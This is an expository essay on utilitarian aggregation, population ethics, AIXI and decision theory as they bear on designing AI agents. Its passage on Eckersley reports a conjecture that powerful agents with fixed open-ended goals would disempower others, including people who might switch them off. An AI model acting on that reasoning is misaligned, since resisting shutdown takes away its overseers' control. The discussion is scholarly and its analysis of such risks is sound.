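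The representation theorem shows only that an agent with orderly preferences maximises the expectation of some function, which need not be total well-being. An agent could care about everyone, measure each outcome by the well-being of the worst-off person, and maximise the expected value of that measure. It would satisfy all the axioms without adding anything up across people. Concluding that a rational agent who cares about everyone must maximise expected total well-being confuses utility in the theorem's sense with utility as well-being.

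So utilitarians need a separate argument for adding across people. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds almost no such argument in Bentham or John Stuart Mill. John Harsanyi offered one in 1955.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people and the lotteries they might face. It has three premises:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
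2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

The conclusion is that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

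V(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*x*),

where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s decision-theoretic utility and each weight *w*ᵢ is positive. The better of two lotteries is the one with the higher expected V.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. In between, Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Compare two ways of using a fair coin:

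| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Together** | Ann: apple; Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut; Bob: coconut |
| **Apart** | Ann: apple; Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut; Bob: strawberry |

Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. The lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. If we set V at 0 when both get coconuts, this means that

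0.5 × V(apple, strawberry) = 0.5 × V(apple, coconut) + 0.5 × V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people their fruit equals the value of giving only Ann hers plus the value of giving only Bob his. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, the overall ranking must match Ann's by the Pareto principle, so V(apple, coconut) must be Ann's utility for an apple times a fixed weight. Likewise, V(coconut, strawberry) must be Bob's utility for a strawberry times a fixed weight. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8, and each person's weight is 0.5, the overall value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

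The three premises allow unequal weights. For example, a planner who gave Ann a weight of 0.9 and Bob a weight of 0.1 would satisfy them. Equal treatment requires a further principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying this principle requires comparing Ann's level with Bob's, which we cannot do from their preferences alone.

Egalitarians can also reject the first step of the proof. In the "together" lottery, Ann and Bob both do well or both do badly, while in "apart" one always does better than the other. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer "together", even though neither Ann nor Bob prefers it. Such a person could accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain and reject it for lotteries.

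In another argument, Harsanyi imagined a rational observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Such an observer would maximise the average of people's utilities, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the population is fixed. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but did not let the observer use probabilities, and concluded that the observer would protect the worst-off.

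### One kidney and two patients

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, discuss a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients. Ann and Bob need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital could give it to Ann or toss a coin. If a transplant for either patient has a value of 1, the expected values are:

- Give it to Ann: 1
- Toss a coin: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

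Under Harsanyi's theorem, the hospital is therefore indifferent. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. If Diamond is right, the overall ranking violates the independence axiom, and Harsanyi's first premise is false.

John Broome replies by including fairness in the description of the outcomes. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" then differs from "Ann gets the kidney and Bob never had a chance". If the unfairness lowers an outcome's value by 0.1, giving the kidney straight to Ann is worth 0.9, and preferring the toss violates no axiom. As with the Allais choices, though, this reply needs a limit on how finely we can describe outcomes. The theory would also require preferences about impossible options, as it did with hot-weather lemonade on a cold weekend. In one such option, there is no draw but Bob is certain to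 lose a fair one.

Another way to favour the toss is to drop the assumption that the patients follow expected utility theory. If each patient values a half-chance of a kidney at more than half the value of a kidney, the two half-chances add up to more than 1, the value of a kidney. But in Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a half-chance is usually worth less than half. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², each half-chance is worth 0.25 and the toss is worth 0.5 in total, so the hospital should give the kidney to Ann.

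Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, when the patients share an attitude to risk and the Pareto principle holds, the toss is better only if the planner dislikes inequality more than the patients dislike risk. They prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake. On this theory, the toss can be better even if the planner still adds up what each lottery is worth to each person, but accepting it means giving up the version of expected utility theory that Harsanyi used.

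### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that Harsanyi identified his weighted sum with the utilitarianism of Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, and John Weymark developed the objection. The numbers in the theorem are decision-theoretic utilities, and the premises don't show that they measure amounts of well-being.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann and Bob could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other none. Bentham's total, the sum of well-being, is 10 in both cases. The total in Harsanyi's theorem, the sum of utilities, is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5 for the equal split and √10 + 0 ≈ 3.2 for the unequal one, so the equal split is better. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and it satisfies all three of the theorem's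 premises. Sen concluded that the aggregation theorem was "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018).

Harsanyi thought it pointless to add up these utilities while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves gives a better reason for calling them welfare. If someone says that one cubic box is twice as big as another, they might mean twice the width, surface area or volume. The ordinary meaning of "big" determines which box is bigger, but not which of these measures "twice as big" refers to. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, since people could say which of two lives was better but had no settled meaning for "twice as good". If so, Harsanyi could choose decision-theoretic utility as the measure and still be talking about well-being.

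If Greaves is right, much of the dispute is about words. Both sides could prefer the equal split. Sen could say that it gives priority to the worse-off, and Harsanyi that the second five units add less well-being than the first five. However, Greaves accepts that the theorem alone supports only a weighted sum.

If well-being does have a definite scale, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue, the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. Using the square root of well-being gives priority to the worse-off, but it also means that a person would decline a coin toss that would either double their well-being or reduce it to zero. Bentham's sum follows only if such a toss is exactly as good for a person as keeping what they have. Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that the theorem, together with impartiality, requires everyone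 to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This is a modest reason to think that even someone with a good life should be indifferent to the toss.

### When the number of people varies

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, but choices about climate policy or fertility treatment affect how many people will exist. In 1984, Derek Parfit used the mere addition paradox to show how hard it is to rank populations of different sizes. In the version below, a life at level 100 is excellent and any life above 0 is worth living. A life at 3 is barely worth living, and Parfit imagined such a life as little more than potatoes and Muzak.

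| Population | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 101 and 999,000 at 1 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| B | 1,000,000 at 2 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000,000 at 3 | 3,000,000 | 3 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, since the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems at least as good as A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. Z is better than B because everyone is better off in Z. By transitivity, Z is better than A. Yet most people think that A, with its thousand excellent lives, is at least as good as Z. Parfit gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that some population like Z is better than any population like A.

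Ranking populations by total well-being puts Z on top. Ranking them by average well-being favours A, but it has a worse problem. Adding the 999,000 people at level 1 to A would lower the average to about 1.1, while adding one person tortured to a level of −1,000 would lower it only to 98.9, so the average view prefers adding the tortured person.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that the conflict survives even if they do. The proof shows that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

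| Condition | Roughly |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, a perfectly equal one is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other |
| General non-extreme priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as a slight gain for one person |
| Non-elitism | It is at least as good to lower one top life slightly if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level |
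| Weak non-sadism | For some number of miserable lives, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those |
| Weak quality addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones |

Total utilitarianism violates the last condition. It prefers a population with 1,000 people at −100 and 300,000 at 1, which totals 200,000, to the thousand excellent lives in A. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one by giving more weight to suffering than to happiness.

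### Eckersley's argument against a single utility function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) concludes that machines that make high-stakes decisions, such as allocating doctors' time, assessing defendants or controlling weapons, should not have a single utility function. A utility function over states of the world ranks every pair of states, so a system that has one must violate at least one of the principles behind each impossibility theorem. Learning the function from people would not help, because people hold the same conflicting principles. If we asked them to compare each population in the table with the next, and then Z with A, many people's preferences would form a cycle.

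Eckersley instead proposes making the system uncertain, for example by leaving some comparisons open, as an agent with a preferential gap does. But leaving only A and Z open would not work, because the other three judgements still imply that Z is better than A. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must be open.

The other way is to give a probability to each complete ranking. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements in the circle, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 25% or more. In a circle of *n* judgements, at least one is 1/*n* or more.

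However, leaving comparisons open does not satisfy the principles. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem does not assume completeness. Its conditions require one population to be at least as good as another, and leaving the two unranked violates that requirement, as does ranking them the opposite way. A system with gaps can avoid endorsing the opposite of a principle, but it still has to give up part of the principle.

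Parfit hoped that imprecision in value would block the Repugnant Conclusion. In a long series of populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the one before, neighbouring populations may be only "imprecisely" equal in value. Imprecise equality is not transitive, so the first population can still be better than the final one. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius thinks this might work if the best things in life, such as art and deep friendship, disappear along the way. It is less clear why it should work if the final population has just as much of them but more pain. Giving up transitivity does not remove the conflict either, because Arrhenius's *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* proves impossibility theorems without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

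An uncertain system still has to act, and Eckersley concedes that any rule for choosing what to do will sometimes violate the principles, if only through inaction. If the system gives each ranking a utility function and maximises the probability-weighted average, it has a single utility function again. Uncertainty makes a difference only if the system uses another rule, such as taking the option most likely to be best when it leads by a set margin and otherwise asking a human. The case for that rule depends on human supervision being valuable in hard cases, which the theorems do not establish.

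The theorems show that every utility function over populations has some implication that most people dislike. A designer could accept one of these implications, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept. The strength of this objection depends on how often the disagreement affects real decisions. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that every theory of population ethics recommends the same climate policy, in which case the disagreement would not affect that choice.

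Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. He conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof. The exception could cover many cases, since people who might switch a system off threaten nearly every objective it could have.

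### Value without an upper limit

A designer who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can use total well-being as the utility function. This total has no maximum, even if there is a limit to how good one life can be, because there could always be more people. The lack of a maximum creates further problems for evaluating gambles.

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

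½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Bernoulli's point about the diminishing value of money does not help if the prizes are amounts of utility, such as 2 million happy lives, 4 million, 8 million and so on.

An agent that maximises expected total well-being would give up a flourishing civilisation of a trillion people to play the game once, despite a 75% chance of ending up with 4 million people or fewer. Its winnings would be finite, so it would then give them up to play again. Like anyone who gives a prize infinite value, it would also violate the continuity axiom.

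Finite gambles can be nearly as bad. Suppose the agent can repeatedly take a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world's well-being and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each round raises the expected total by 2%, so the agent always accepts. After 20 rounds the expected total is 49% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 700,000.

An upper bound on utility prevents this. For example, we could give a world with *T* billion happy lives a value of *T*/(*T* + 10), which gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. The St Petersburg gamble then has an expected value below 1, and the agent eventually stops doubling.

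The bound has drawbacks. A world of 90 billion happy lives has a value of 0.9, so the agent would refuse any gamble with a 10% chance of an empty world, however many lives it might add. The value of helping people also depends on how many others exist. Ten billion happy lives are worth 0.5 on their own but add only 0.009 to a world that already has 90 billion, even if those 90 billion live in a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect.

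The bound also conflicts with Harsanyi's Pareto principle. Suppose all 90 billion people are offered a single gamble with an 80% chance of doubling everyone's well-being and a 20% chance of leaving everyone with none. If each person wants to maximise their expected well-being, they would all accept. The bounded agent would overrule them, because it values the gamble at 0.8 × 180/190 ≈ 0.76 and their current situation at 0.9. The bound does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either, because a larger total still has a higher value.

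### Standards for roles instead of a total

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the aim of aligning AI with everyone's combined preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and that combining them hides disagreement.

Developers of AI systems that learn from people often assume that the probability of a person choosing an option is proportional to *e*^(β*U*), where *U* is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If 60% of choices favour answer X, 40% favour answer Y, and β is 1, the model gives X a utility about 0.4 higher than Y's, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. The difference is the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 60% of people strongly favour X and 40% strongly favour Y.

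Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which its stakeholders would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, while a narrower system would follow standards specific to its task. In the kidney case, a hospital could adopt a rule of tossing a coin to decide between equal claims. This rule gives Diamond's answer without measuring anyone's well-being, and people with different theories of fairness could all support it.

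The most serious objection is that the aggregation problem returns when people have to agree on the standards. If they disagree, a vote has to combine their rankings of the possible rules, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Requiring unanimity would let any one person block a change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement-based methods, which look for terms each party can accept rather than maximise a total. These methods are most likely to work when a role is narrow and the people it affects can take part. A system that divides a health budget between fertility treatment and care for the elderly helps determine who will exist. Its standards would have to set how much possible future lives count, and the people who might live them cannot join the negotiation.

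## Attempts to specify the ideal agent from first principles

The axioms of decision theory require an agent to maximise expected utility, but they do not specify its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has evidence. An agent that had to cope with any environment would need a rule for choosing one. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It remains the fullest attempt to write down the ideal agent as a single formula.

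### A prior over programs

Evidence cannot replace a prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Someone learns that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess 0, because "every number stays the same" is a simple rule. But the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits just as well and gives 9. The past success of simple rules doesn't justify choosing the simpler one, because expecting that success to continue is a guess of the same kind.

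In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program. We choose a reference machine, a computer that can run any program written in 0s and 1s. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

This universal prior works well for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a program generates a sequence of bits without any randomness, the number of bits Solomonoff's method gets wrong is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates it. Using a different reference machine changes that length by at most a constant.

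### AIXI's formula

AIXI uses this prior to choose actions. At each step it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r* between 0 and 1. Its action at step *t* is

*a*ₜ = arg max{*a*ₜ} Σ{*e*ₜ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*e*ₘ} (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ{*p*} 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the braces show what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

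- Each *p* is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and prints percepts, so it describes one way the environment might work. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would print exactly the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ in response to the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. These include the percepts AIXI has already received, so any program that got the past wrong drops out.
- The bracket is the total reward from now until step *m*, the horizon.
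- The alternating sums and maxima describe planning. AIXI averages over the percepts it might receive, and assumes that at each later step it will take the best action in light of what it has seen by then.
- The arg max at the front selects the current action with the highest resulting value.

Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons, and only two programs fit its history.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the total | Button A pays | Button B pays |
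|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 bits | 1/8 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 5 bits | 1/32 | 20% | 0.5 | 1 |

With one step left, A has an expected reward of 0.5 and B only 0.2, so AIXI presses A. With ten steps left, pressing A every time has an expected reward of 5. Pressing B first has a 20% chance of revealing a button that gives 1 every time, for a total of 10. Otherwise AIXI gets nothing on the first step, rules out Q, and expects 4.5 from pressing A on the other nine. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries B. It explores like this whenever more than four steps remain, even though the formula contains no separate instruction to explore.

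### What AIXI achieves

Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a weaker result that does hold, which is that no agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Shane Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as this weighted average, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent by definition. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. For example, if Q is the true program and one step remains, an agent that always presses B earns 1, while AIXI earns 0.5.

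AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, though not necessarily those of actions it never takes.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. To decide which programs belong in the sum, it would have to know whether a program that is still running will ever print its next percept. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program. However, a computer can in principle produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on an action within any chosen margin of the best. Mathematicians call this limit-computable. There is no general way to tell when the guesses have settled.

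Some computable policies score almost as well as AIXI if later rewards count for less. One is a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period, but someone would first have to work out those actions. Hutter designed a more practical variant, AIXI*tl*, which limits the length and running time of the policies it considers and requires a proof that a policy does not overestimate its expected reward. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a prior that stops even this variant from ever acting.

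### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

Someone has to choose AIXI's reference machine, although Hutter described AIXI as having no parameters. On a different machine, Q might take 3 bits and P might take 5. AIXI would then give Q a probability of 80% and press B even with one step left.

Leike and Hutter show that the effect can be far worse. In one construction, AIXI has a fixed lifetime, and every program must begin with one extra bit for each step of that lifetime. If a step's bit is 1, the environment swaps the two buttons at that step. Every string of extra bits has the same weight, so at each step a button is equally likely to act as itself or as the other. All policies then have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

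Another construction makes AIXI follow almost any policy. It takes a policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing A, and a machine with a very short program for a particular environment. This environment behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy, but pays 0 forever once AIXI departs from it. Leike and Hutter call the result a dogmatic prior. With a short enough program, AIXI might be 99% sure that any departure leads to zero reward forever, which makes a departure worth at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will then keep pressing A as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so. It cannot learn from experience that its belief is wrong, because the environment it fears looks exactly like a normal one until it departs from the policy.

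A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even on easy tasks. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. The prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, when tossing a coin would get half right. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem because later punishment can't deter it.

A bad prior does much more harm to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on a prior, which is determined by the choice of reference machine. With a suitable choice, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

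AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is not a reason to prefer AIXI, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For example, any rival to a policy that always presses A must press B at some point. There is a computable environment that leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that presses A and 0 forever to one that presses B. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good in all of them.

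"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" identifies one criterion that excludes some policies without depending on the choice of universal Turing machine. It requires an agent's average performance to approach that of the best policy for the true environment. AIXI does not meet this criterion, and a variant with extra exploration meets it only by taking actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet the criterion by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, because the best policy inside the trap does no better.

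Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine, which we would need in order to reject these as unnatural. If we required a short program for translating between the chosen machine and a familiar one, we would still have to choose the familiar one.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative. They propose a prior that favours programs that are short given everything the learner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "text of Hamlet" specify the whole play. They prove that a rival predictor can do better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This is a good reason to accept a relative prior for prediction, but it does not solve the problem of dogmatic priors, because the theorem compares predictors that see the same data.

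### The horizon and the size of the stakes

The horizon is another choice. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter suggested an enormous horizon, such as 2^(2^16) steps, but was unsure whether the choice would be a minor detail or a central topic. In the button example, moving the horizon from three steps to ten changes AIXI's first action.

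Removing the horizon can leave an agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if the agent first presses a button at step *t*. Pressing it at step 100 yields 0.99, and at step 1,000 yields 0.999. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the discount rate.

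AIXI's rewards also have an upper limit, unlike total well-being. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility is unbounded and computable from its percepts.

A program's weight halves with each extra bit, but the largest utility it can describe grows much faster than the weight shrinks. Suppose a 100-bit program describes a world with a utility of 10^(10^10), which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The program's weight is about 10^(−30), which removes only 30 of those zeros. Slightly longer programs can describe vastly larger utilities, so the terms in the expected-utility sum keep growing and the sum never settles on a finite value. The St Petersburg gamble also has an infinite expected value, but a person can decline to play it, whereas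 this problem affects every option, including staying at home.

An earlier paper by de Blanc, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows that the expected values of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. De Blanc suggests that a bound may be the simplest remedy, though one could instead exclude some computable worlds from the prior or use a utility function that no computer can calculate. For a utilitarian, a bound has the drawbacks described earlier.

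### Death or ignorance

AIXI maximises a reward that arrives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a utility function over whole histories, so that a designer could specify a goal directly. Their agent then needs a way to interpret the probability that goes missing when a program stops predicting. For example, a program might print three percepts and then run forever without printing a fourth, so that the probabilities of the possible fourth percepts add up to less than 1.

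If a program that the agent uses to predict its observations stops producing output, the agent could treat this as a chance of death. The history would end there, and the utility function would have to assign a value to histories that end early. Alternatively, the agent could treat it as ignorance about what happens next. It would then consider every possible continuation and, under the rule that Wyeth and Hutter examine, assume the worst.

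Their "perilous environment" shows how this matters. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives a reward of 1 or 2 accordingly. Whenever it chooses 2, there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half as much at the first step, a quarter as much at the second, and so on. If stopping means death, the two constant policies have these values:

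- Always 1: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + … = 1
- Always 2: ½ × ½ × 2 + ¼ × ¼ × 2 + … = 2/3

In the second line, the first fraction in each term is the discount and the second is the chance of surviving that long. The agent chooses the safe option.

If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible reward at every missing step, which is 1 because the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. This adds ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¾ + … = 2/3 to the second policy's value, raising it to 4/3, and the agent chooses action 2. If 0 were also a possible reward, the agent would assume 0 at every missing step, and the second policy's value would be only 2/3.

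The death interpretation is also odd, because it can make the agent better off dying. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Always choosing 2 is then worth −1/3, compared with −1 if there were no risk of death. Shifting a utility scale normally changes no decision, but here it can, because death stays at 0 while everything else moves.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also don't think that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. So a designer who has chosen a machine, a horizon and a utility function still has to decide how to interpret a hypothesis that stops producing output.

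### An agent inside its own world

The programs AIXI uses to model its environment receive its actions as input from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who has no reason to think that the game is running their own mind. A real machine, however, is part of the world it acts on. Someone could damage it or rewrite its code, but AIXI is defined as if nothing in the environment could alter its policy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that an embedded agent's models must fit inside the world they describe, and that the agent has to reason about itself as part of that world.

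AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, but no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. It therefore has no exact hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI, so two AIXIs playing a game could not model each other correctly.

The most direct repair applies Solomonoff's prior to actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI and test it in a simple environment where each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the prior never reliably learns this rule. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in environments without randomness. The failure may not matter in practice, because an adversary has to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

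Another repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It avoids contradiction because it may answer randomly in borderline cases. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself has more than a 50% chance of printing 1, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle says yes half the time. The program then has exactly a 50% chance of printing 1, which makes this a borderline case where a random answer is allowed.

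*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this device to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy, along with ideal responses for agents uncertain which policies in the set the other players follow. Agents can therefore assign some probability to the policies their opponents actually follow, even when those opponents are as capable as they are. Versions of these agents that sometimes test a hypothesis by acting on it learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. They do so even when they do not know the game. The whole construction is limit-computable.

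*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that these oracles also improve prediction. The ideal predictor becomes one of its own hypotheses, and it can learn patterns that cover only part of a sequence, such as every even bit repeating the previous one, even if the odd bits follow no computable rule. It can also learn rules that only limit the probability of the next bit to a range.

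*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. A universe with two similar agents can be described by a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both agents. A prior that favours short programs therefore leads the agent to expect similar agents to behave as it does.

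These versions correct how AIXI models itself and other agents, but they still assume unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes it unclear how a reflective agent would handle improvements to its own intelligence. An agent that predicts its own actions also faces the new question of whether to treat its choice as evidence about the rest of the world.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

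| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given that the player makes a particular choice. With utility proportional to money, the expected values are:

- Closed box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

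So it recommends taking only the closed box. It would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about. The money is already in place, so the probability *q* that the closed box is full is the same for both options:

- Closed box: *q* × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever *q* is. Under both theories, the player should maximise expected utility, but the theories use different probabilities to calculate it. The smoker deciding whether to quit should do so under either theory, because quitting does lengthen life.

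Evidential theorists point out that players who take one box usually leave with a million. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that each of those players could have had another $1,000. They also offer a counterexample in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung disease and a taste for cigarettes. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking because it would be evidence of having the gene, even though giving it up would not change the gene. Defenders of the theory answer that someone who notices a craving already has this evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it.

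Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also operate elsewhere. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results, given everything that runs or models the same procedure. If the predictor works by modelling the player's reasoning, the closed box is usually full when the procedure outputs "one box". The expected values are again 990,000 and 11,000, so the agent takes one box. It would also smoke in the gene example, because the gene is not a model of its reasoning. The theory's main difficulty is that it depends on what would follow if a fixed mathematical procedure had a different output, and there is no agreed way to work this out.

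Copies of an AI system could face a similar choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents decide separately whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because a defector gets more whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent reasons evidentially, so it expects its twin to make the same choice, compares 3 with 1, and cooperates. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating.

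Ordinary AIXI follows causal decision theory because its formula treats actions as external inputs, so choosing an action gives it no evidence about the environment. Joint AIXI is closer to evidential decision theory because its own actions change the weights of its hypotheses.

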